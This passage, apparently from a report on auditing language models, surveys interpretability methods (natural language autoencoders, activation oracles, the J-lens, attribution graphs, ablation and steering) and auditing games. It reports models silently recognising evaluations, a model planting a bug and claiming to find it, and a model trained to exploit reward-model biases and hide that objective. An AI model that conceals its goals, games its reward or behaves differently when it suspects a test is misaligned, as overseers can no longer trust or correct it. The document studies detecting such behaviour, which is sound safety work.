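The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because each description has a known target, the original activation. The verbalizer outputs words, which training cannot adjust by small amounts, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. Descriptions with a smaller reconstruction error earn a higher reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. Both models train at the same time.

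A language model that has not been trained on activations produces nonsense when given one in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses. After this warm start, the two models together explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. The descriptions keep the style of Opus 4.5's guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions also inherit unknown biases.

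The objective does not require a description to be true. Suppose the activation (0.60, 0.80) comes from a passage about the records of a Korean dynasty, and the passage names no king. From the description "Korean court records", the reconstructor computes (0.50, 0.70), a squared error of 0.02. From "Korean court records about King Jungjong", it computes (0.58, 0.79), an error of 0.0005. The false description earns the higher reward because the king's name helps identify the dynasty and the period.

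The training objective does not require readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers checked the later NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

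### Accuracy and invented detail

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each reading a layer two thirds of the way through its model. They used five tasks where they knew in advance something the activation should contain, such as a user trait that the context reveals. Scores on all five tasks improved with training for all three models, though some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification task.

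The Opus 4.6 NLA explained less variance than the other two throughout training, yet it scored best on four of the five tasks. Variance explained is therefore a poor way to compare NLAs of different models. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores show that the descriptions carry information, but not that they reveal anything beyond the text.

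The descriptions also contain invented details, at a rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call "substantial". They had Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions by the Opus 4.6 NLA and compare them with the text. Claims about the theme of a passage were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other specifics. Most false claims were still related to the passage. For example, one description of a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention.

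Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting related ones did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. This fits the example of the king, although the differences were too noisy to show which individual claims were false. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, so rewarding reconstruction is probably not the main cause of false claims.

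Repetition is a more practical sign that a claim is true. When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They advise auditors to look for recurring themes and distrust single details. But all of this evidence concerns claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. There is no equivalent check for a claim that the model suspected a test, and these reading habits may not work for such claims.

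### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

One of Anthropic's safety tests examines whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is having an affair and is about to retire the model. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

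To measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from its responses in each transcript, ran the NLA on each token, and had another model grade the descriptions. They counted a transcript as a case of recognition if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

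They applied this to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. The measured rate of test recognition exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Written mentions exceeded 5% only in the blackmail evaluation. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives a measured rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with under 1% on ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

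The 5% line comes from a small control of 50 internal transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The method flagged two of them, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate on such traffic could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. A rate of 26% is clearly above that range, but 6% is within it. Small errors also add up, because the method flags a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If one description in 1,000 did so by mistake, the method would flag about 5% of ordinary transcripts.

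The method can also miss a model's recognition that it is being tested, even when the model states it openly. Across the whole blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than Opus 4.6 expressed it in writing. Sampling explains part of the gap. If 40 tokens in a response of 4,000 express the suspicion, 50 random draws will include at least one of them only about 40% of the time. However, the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either. The NLA's recall was poor on the only evaluation with many written statements to compare against.

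### Checks by independent methods

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how likely it was to do so and checked whether the NLA measurement changed accordingly. In one check, they compared evaluations with real use. In another, they added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations, or subtracted it. They had obtained this direction without the NLA, from prompts that did or did not announce a test. Adding it raised the measured rate of test recognition on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate on all of them.

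They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measured rate fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These checks are good evidence that the measurement tracks something related to being tested. They are weaker evidence that it tracks suspicion, because rewriting a prompt also stops it looking like an exam, and an NLA that only recognised the format would respond in much the same way. One description that counted as recognition was "Consistent with swebench task format". The same problem affected probes for evaluation awareness, which Noël found depended heavily on prompt wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to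 compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% does not mean the model thought it was being tested 20% of the time.

They had firmer corroboration for several other behaviours of Opus 4.6, because the descriptions pointed to something that a different method could find.

| Behaviour | Explanation drawn from the NLA | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English prompt in Russian | The model had decided that the user's first language was Russian | They found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies |
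| The model reported a sum as 491 when a rigged tool returned 492 | It had worked out 491 before calling the tool | A trace of SAE features showed the earlier answer outweighing the tool's |
| It ended a couplet with "rabbit" | It had chosen the rhyme before starting the line | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and adding the resulting change to the activation, altered the rhyme about half the time |

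The Russian case is the most useful example for auditors to follow. The description suggested a hypothesis that nobody had thought to test, and the evidence for it came from the training data.

An NLA reads one layer, and what it finds can depend on which layer that is. In an auditing test on another model, a planted motive appeared in the output of an NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint, but not in the output of one that read a layer two thirds of the way through.

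### Asking an oracle

An auditor with one specific question might read hundreds of NLA descriptions without finding an answer. With an activation oracle, the auditor can ask the question directly. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the method in *Activation Oracles* (2025), making each oracle by adding a small set of trained weights to a copy of the model under study. The oracle receives activations at reserved positions in its prompt, followed by a question in ordinary language, such as whether the model is aware of being tested.

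This training needs examples with known answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists three tasks in the standard training method: conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text just before or after an activation. In the conversations, researchers know the answer because they gave the model its instructions. They might tell a model to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, save activations from the exchange, and then ask the oracle what the assistant is doing. Researchers can't write such examples for a motive that no one has identified, so the oracle has to generalise to questions about those motives.

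Karvonen and colleagues used a training set of about a million examples to train oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. They then applied them, without further training, to fine-tuned versions of the same models. This suits an auditor who wants to examine a new version of a model without training a new oracle.

Later tests exposed several weaknesses. Donnelly and colleagues tried and failed to predict their model's section sign with an oracle and other instruments. They asked the oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" at three depths, then asked again with the two options reversed in case it favoured the later one.

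Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question could shift the score by about 10% in either direction. Asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They also compared two ways of preparing a model to become an oracle. NLA training helped, but training the model to reproduce the text before an activation took less compute and was often about as good. After two or three million examples of this second kind of training, however, the oracles' responses on one task were attempts to reproduce the text instead of answers to the question.

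An oracle's answer also doesn't indicate the oracle's confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers from published oracles for Qwen3 were too generic to check.

The wording of a question can also suggest its answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle can reply "yes" because that is a plausible guess. An NLA gets no such hint, so it is stronger evidence if its description mentions Russian. But an auditor can ask an oracle the same question about hundreds of activations and compare the answers, which is harder with an NLA's free descriptions.

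An oracle's answer may be correct even if the audited model never worked it out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes how an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text alone. Given an activation from the blackmail test, it might recover the emails about Kyle and conclude that they look staged, which would not show whether the audited model had concluded the same. One way to check is to give the text to an ordinary language model, ask the same question, and see whether the oracle does any better.

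*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's negative answer, such as "The model does not suspect a test," may therefore mean only that the oracle cannot report the suspicion.

### Words the model is ready to say

Anthropic researchers introduced the J-lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change to an activation would affect the model's output, either immediately or later in the text. It doesn't use a second language model, so no part of it can invent an explanation.

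A table of numbers called a Jacobian records this effect. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final layer's stream for a tiny change in one number of the intermediate stream. The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers averaged it:

**J**ₗ = average of ∂**x**(final, t′) / ∂**x**(l, t).

Here **x**(l, t) is the stream at layer l and token t, and **x**(final, t′) is the stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one. The average runs over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation **x**, the lens multiplies it by **J**ₗ and applies the model's own unembedding, **U**:

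scores = softmax(**U** · norm(**J**ₗ**x**)).

The norm function rescales the list as the model does, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities rank every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose an intermediate layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), while the final layer represents "spider" as (0, 1) and "web" as (1, 0). In one prompt, a small change in the first number at the intermediate layer changes the second number at the final layer by 1.2 times as much. In another prompt, the factor is 0.8. All other effects are zero. The average factor is 1, so **J**ₗ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and the lens ranks "spider" first. The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding without this correction and would rank "web" first.

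The readouts can show steps that never appear in the output. While Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top-ranked result was 21, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. But readouts from roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers mainly show the next token.

### The J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction under the lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the J-space as all combinations of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

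The J-space seems to carry most of what a model can report. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped one part at a time for that of another item. The new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the inside part, and in 5% when they swapped the outside part, which held about 93% of the variance.

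The title of Anthropic's paper compares the J-space to the shared workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when this workspace makes it available to many brain processes. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the J-space is a significant finding whether or not the comparison holds, and the finding is what matters for an audit.

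The J-lens may not work equally well on every model. *J-Lens*, a report of a failed replication on GPT-2, found that the logit lens did better on one measure in all 11 layers tested. The replication used 30 prompts at first and then 150, far fewer than 1,000, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. An auditor can, with little effort, run both lenses on cases with a known answer and keep the one that works better.

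### The J++ lens

A few extreme values can distort a simple average. If nine token positions give a factor of 1 and a tenth gives 41, the average is 5, which is typical of none of them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy values to the J-lens. Their J++ lens, published in October 2026, groups similar activations at each layer, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts.

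The J++ lens also adopts a correction from *R-lens*, which changes how errors spread in the Jacobian calculation and gives clearer readouts in early layers. A final filter removes spurious words. The lens is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that it revealed intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, but they present the work as preliminary.

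### What a list of sayable words leaves out

Better averaging does not help with concepts that have no single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears in the lens as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to connect. A more diffuse idea, such as going along with a user's mistake to avoid an argument, might not produce any recognisable words.

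A list also omits how its words relate to one another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the word "fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 read the invented emails in a blackmail test, when Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had fabricated, and when Opus 4.6 decided to plant a bug in some code and claim to have discovered it. Only in the last case was the model doing the faking, so an auditor who saw only the word could mistake a model that had noticed a deception for one that was committing it.

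Some behaviour bypasses the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared at many positions. The model evidently tracked the length in both cases, but the count appeared in the lens only when the model needed a number to report or reason with.

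A word that appears in the lens may also have nothing to do with the behaviour being studied. "Spanish" appeared while the model continued a Spanish passage, but swapping it for "French" did not change the language of the continuation.

These results matter for audits because training could make a bad habit as automatic as line breaking. The researchers do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch misaligned plans. The J-lens also failed to predict the section sign, which supports their caution.

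### Costs

| | NLA | Activation oracle | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled answers | None, but the warm start needs another model's summaries | Needed for part of the training | None |
| Preparation | About 576 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model | 10 GPU-hours for 8 billion parameters, 90 for 70 billion | One averaged matrix per layer, from 1,000 prompts |
| One reading | About 500 tokens of text | A short answer | One matrix multiplication per layer, then the unembedding |
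| Typical fault | Invented details | Plausible guesses that follow the question | Isolated or ambiguous words |

The GPU-hours come from different models and two types of chip, so they only roughly show how much compute each method needs. The gap is much larger for reading. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript with an NLA would produce about five million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. The J-lens uses little enough compute to run while a model is working. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering test on GPT-2 medium, found that reading the lens during generation added almost no overhead when the list of candidate words was short.

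An auditor can run the J-lens over a whole transcript and use an NLA only at positions where the lens produces interesting words. This saves a lot of computing, but it skips the positions where the lens output fails to reveal something. The auditor can estimate how much is missed by also running the NLA on a random sample of positions.

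## Testing whether an internal signal causes the behaviour

A probe, an SAE entry or a J-lens word can support the claim that a model carried the signal "this is a test" while it refused a dangerous request. The auditor has to intervene on that signal to show that it caused the refusal. How much an intervention proves depends on its size, what replaces the original activation, and what the auditor compares the result with.

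### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a signal. The auditor sets an activation to zero or replaces it with its average over many prompts (mean ablation). The auditor can also ablate a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one saved from a run on another prompt, as in the example of the capitals of France and Italy. Path patching is a narrower version that passes the replacement to only one later component, which isolates a single connection.

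Steering means adding or subtracting a direction at a chosen strength to see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 with a direction associated with being tested.

The results of patching are easy to quantify. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The auditor changes "Dallas" to "Oakland", and the model answers "Sacramento". The auditor then reruns the altered prompt, but replaces the residual stream at one layer and token with the values from the clean run on the original prompt. The scores below are invented.

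| Run | Score for "Austin" | Score for "Sacramento" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Dallas) | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Altered (Oakland) | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| Patched (Oakland, with one activation from the Dallas run) | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2 |

The share of the difference that the patch restores is

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 80%.

This activation therefore carries most of the information that separates the two answers. Repeating the patch at every layer and token would show where that information travels, but not what makes the model name a capital, because both prompts ask for one. Sharkey and colleagues note the same limit in their example, where patching cannot show how the model identified the answer as a city. To check whether a model refuses because a prompt looks like a test, an auditor therefore needs one prompt that looks like a test and one that doesn't, with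 as few other differences as possible. Otherwise the patch may change the refusal by carrying over a difference in style.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran a similar experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suppressed a group of features for Texas during the Dallas prompt and activated features for California that they had found with the Oakland prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it worked out the state before naming the capital. Some features for Dallas also promoted "Austin" directly, without going through the state.

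### Attribution graphs

Each patch needs its own run of the model, so testing millions of features takes a lot of compute. A list of important features also doesn't show how they combine, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives as the reason for studying circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which map the features that contribute to one output and the connections between them. Lindsey and colleagues used one of these graphs to find the Texas features.

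The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the replacement MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, then substituted its outputs for those of the MLPs. The resulting model had the same most likely next token as the original for 50% of prompts in a sample that excluded very easy predictions.

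A substitute model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep the attention patterns from the original run and add error terms, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. This makes the output match the original exactly, however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that both models reach the answer in the same way.

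The graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error term and candidate output. The strength of a connection is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by a weight. If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to the "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the connection contributes 1. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so the auditor can trace an answer backwards and see how much each node contributed to the next.

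Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output, and typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from error terms and pruned nodes. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87 and a graph of 55 nodes scored 0.70. The researchers then group related features by hand, which makes the graph readable but adds their own judgement.

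Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model computed. They warn that the method would quite probably miss a computation that matters for safety.

Some of the failures occur on prompts an auditor would care about. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a request for malware written with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the request's words were error terms, and they could not find out what had led to the refusal. The graphs also show only active features. A model might comply with a harmful request because something suppressed a feature that normally leads to refusal, and that feature would not appear in the graph.

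The graphs also don't explain how attention patterns form, because the method keeps those patterns fixed. In one example, the model was asked in what year the Second World War ended and correctly chose B from three options. The graph traced the answer to a feature for the correct option but did not show how the model determined which option was correct, because that step happened through attention. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

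The most demanding step is training the transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100 chip for a model with 9 billion parameters. A trained reader can then often see the overall picture in a graph within one or two hours, though checking it takes longer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for making the graphs on open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications by researchers from several laboratories.

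A graph describes the substitute model, so what it implies about the original model is a hypothesis until an intervention confirms it. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. Part of this agreement is almost automatic, because when attention is held fixed, the weights that define a connection also determine one feature's direct effect on another. Indirect effects and changes in the output are better tests. In a broader comparison, the substitute and original models responded similarly one layer after a change, but their responses diverged over later layers. A long chain of steps in a graph therefore needs more checking than a short one.

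### Choosing features by their effect

An auditor may want to know only which features make a model misbehave, rather than how the whole computation works. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared two ways of choosing SAE entries to answer this question. The first model they studied came from OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Researchers had trained this model to give inaccurate health information.

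OpenAI's earlier method needed both this model and a well-behaved one. It listed the entries whose activity differed most between the two, steered with each one, and had a language model grade the results. But an entry's activity can change a lot without causing the bad behaviour. For example, training on health information might make entries for medical vocabulary more active.

The newer method needs only the misbehaving model. It estimates what mean ablation of an entry would do to a completion the model has written. If L is the model's loss on the completion, which is low when the model is likely to write it, the estimated change in L is

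ΔL ≈ −(**g** · **d**) × ((**a** − **ā**) · **d**).

Here **a** is the activation at one token of the prompt, **ā** is the average activation over many prompts, and **d** is the entry's direction. The gradient **g** is the rate at which the loss changes with the activation. One backward calculation provides **g** for every entry, whereas ablation would need a separate run for each of the roughly two million entries in a typical dictionary.

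Suppose an entry has a reading of 3 on the prompt and 1 on average, and the loss on a misaligned completion falls by 0.2 for each unit of the reading. Ablating the entry would then raise that loss by an estimated 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, making the completion less likely. For an aligned completion of the same prompt, suppose the loss rises by 0.1 per unit, which gives an estimate of −0.2. The entry's final score is the difference, 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6. Another entry might have a reading of 9, far enough above its average that the earlier method could put it at the top of its list. If the loss on both completions hardly depends on that entry, its score here is close to zero.

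Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these scores over 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions and took the 100 highest-scoring entries. They then steered with each one, subtracting it in the misaligned model or adding it in a well-behaved model. Compared with the 100 entries that the earlier method chose, more of these entries changed the amount of misalignment, and the average change was larger. They found the same using 148 pairs for a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have.

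The same feature, labelled "provocative", came first in both cases. It was active on heated political argument. Adding it to well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest effects of any feature on either method's lists.

These figures show that the entry can produce both behaviours, but not how much of the original misbehaviour it caused. Steering with it made the text aggressive and often violent, which a grader would probably call misaligned even if the original model's bad answers were calm. The results from subtracting entries in the misbehaving model are better evidence for an auditor because they concern the behaviour that needs explaining.

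The formula can also miss a cause. It assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the entry's present reading and its average. If the signal is so strong that a little more or less makes no difference, the gradient is near zero and so is the score, although removing the signal completely might change the answer. An auditor should therefore actually ablate the highest-scoring entries, along with a random sample of low-scoring ones to check for causes the formula missed.

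### Interventions outside the normal range

An intervention can push activations to values that never occur in ordinary use. Sharkey and colleagues warn that models may then behave in unusual ways, which are weak evidence of what they normally do. Setting an activation to zero can have this effect if its usual value is far from zero.

Strong interventions are still common. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, but an auditor would see the same pattern if the feature played only a small part in the behaviour.

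Lindsey and colleagues give an example from a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the attribution graph, the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and less than the features for ordinary recipe contexts. Yet steering negatively on the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so the answer was sensitive to those features even though they were not its main cause.

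As a control, the auditor should measure the signal's range on ordinary text, stay within it where possible and report results at several strengths. Mean ablation and patches from real prompts help keep the signal in that range, although a patched activation can still be unusual in combination with the rest of the run. The auditor should also check that the model answers unrelated questions normally during the intervention. If refusals stop only at a strength where the model also fails at simple arithmetic, the intervention has probably damaged the model more generally.

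The choice of layer needs a control too. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable for exploring a mechanism, but it exaggerates the size of the effect. To avoid this, an auditor can choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

### Random directions of equal size

Some changes in behaviour after an intervention would follow from almost any disturbance of the same size to the network's internal state. If subtracting the "test" direction lowers the refusal rate from 80% to 50%, and subtracting random directions of the same length lowers it to about 55%, most of the drop is not specific to the "test" direction. The auditor should try many random directions, because a single one might have an unusually small effect.

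Random directions can be too weak a control because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, they may fall in parts of the activation space that the model hardly uses. Directions that belong to other features are a stricter control. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, for example, compared their results with the typical range of effects from randomly chosen SAE entries. When an auditor tests many entries, however, some will fall outside that range by chance. If the range covers 95% of random entries, about five of every 100 entries with no special role would fall outside it. The auditor should therefore repeat the test on new prompts for any entry that stands out.

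### Components that compensate

Ablation can also make a real cause look irrelevant. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is above 1, and the signals for "this is a test" and "this request is harmful" each add 2 to the score. When both signals are present, removing either one still leaves the score above 1, so the model still refuses.

| Signals present | Refusal score | Result |
|---|---|---|
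| Both | 4 | Refuses |
| Only "test" | 2 | Refuses |
| Only "harmful" | 2 | Refuses |
| Neither | 0 | Complies |

If either of two signals is enough to make a model refuse, removing one leaves the refusal in place, so an auditor who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel pathways in almost every prompt they studied. For example, when Claude Haiku 3.5 named basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, one pathway depended on his name and another on the word "sport". Features that were inactive before an ablation can also become active after it and make up for the loss.

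As controls, the auditor can ablate the suspected signals together as well as separately, and measure a continuous score in addition to the final answer. In the table, removing one signal halves the refusal score even though the model still refuses. To detect components that become active only after an ablation, the auditor can hold later layers at their original values and compare the result with an ordinary ablation. A larger effect with the later layers held fixed suggests that they compensate for the ordinary ablation.

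### Several explanations for the same behaviour

More than one explanation can pass all these checks. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to explanations of neural networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

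Researchers studying a network that computes XOR found many circuits that did so perfectly without the rest of the network, and many consistent interpretations of the same circuit. They also tested two algorithms as explanations of the network. For each one, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching neurons in the network, then checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms got perfect scores, and each matched several different groups of neurons. Two algorithms can give identical answers through different intermediate steps. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

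This was a tiny network, but there is some evidence of a similar problem in a language model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, for circuits that complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of these circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

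Mahale then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved. Two combinations of settings gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement credited the early layers, and the next most common credited the late ones. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but 27% of pairs of same-size circuits still disagreed about which layers mattered most. For random circuits of the same size the figure was 38%, so the agreement between circuits was not all due to chance. The study covers one small model and one task, and more than half of the usable circuits came from a single measure of success, so the percentages may be quite different for other models, tasks or measures.

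Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. One could require only that it predict the model's behaviour or allow people to change it, which is often enough for an audit. If ablating the "test" direction reduces refusals from 80% to 20% and the controls do not, that result holds whichever circuit produced it. An auditor who claims to have found the mechanism needs more evidence. As a control, the auditor should write down at least one rival explanation and test a prompt or an intervention for which the two predict different results. For a circuit, the auditor should also fix the settings before the search, repeat the search with other reasonable settings, and report only the components that keep appearing.

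## Measuring how much an audit finds, using planted behaviours

An intervention can confirm that a signal affects a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show what the auditor overlooked. To estimate how much an audit misses, researchers need models whose problems they know in advance. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a particular behaviour and to hide it. Investigators who don't know what the behaviour is then examine the model with a given set of tools, and the first group counts how often they identify it. The fraction of attempts that succeed is the recall of the whole audit, which depends on the investigators' skill as well as their tools.

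### A model that tries to please its reward model

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known game. Its target was the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. To build it, researchers invented 52 errors, or biases, that reward models supposedly make when scoring answers. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers had a language model write documents that presented the biases as real research, and trained Haiku on them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases.

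The researchers used the other five biases to test what the model had learned. Biases about chocolate and doctors, for example, are connected only by the documents' claim that reward models have both. The finished model exploited these five biases without having been trained to do so, as well as new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. It had therefore learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed would score well, which gave the game a definite correct answer.

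Without further training, the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores. The researchers therefore trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

### Four teams

Three teams could study the model and a representative sample of its training data. The fourth had only black-box API access and could not search the data. After the teams had investigated freely for a period, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason.

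All three teams with access to the data gave the correct answer. They succeeded by finding the very small part of the data that described the biases. They could then read the full list there, or ask the model for everything it had learned about reward-model biases. The team with only API access did not find the cause.

The team's failure matters because many outside auditors of commercial models have no better access. However, the team lacked both the data and the activations, so its failure does not show which it needed. Anthropic considers the data crucial but advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. A real auditor also can't expect a small set of documents to explain everything wrong with a model.

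Black-box methods did produce clues. When asked to rate its own personality, the model gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When investigators began its reply with what looked like private notes, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. In another study of the same model, researchers had it write both sides of a conversation. While writing as the user, it eventually asked about the central feature of its own behaviour, probably because it had been trained to keep this secret only when writing as the assistant.

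### SAEs against a search engine

One researcher on the fastest team needed only 90 minutes. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE entries until it found one for reward-model biases. The team appeared to have read a concealed motive directly from the activations.

Anthropic then tried semantic search, a simpler method that ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Using the same sentence as its query, this method found the incriminating documents just as well as the SAE did. The sentence and the documents are both about unintended behaviour in AI systems, so the SAE may have done little more than match topics.

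The SAE did better when the investigation started from the odd behaviour. A search using an omelette recipe with chocolate returned only more recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model wrote such a recipe were for reward-model biases, and switching these on and off affected whether the model added chocolate. Anthropic calls these features causally responsible. That claim may need some caution, because steering also changed the soup answer, to which such features had contributed only weakly.

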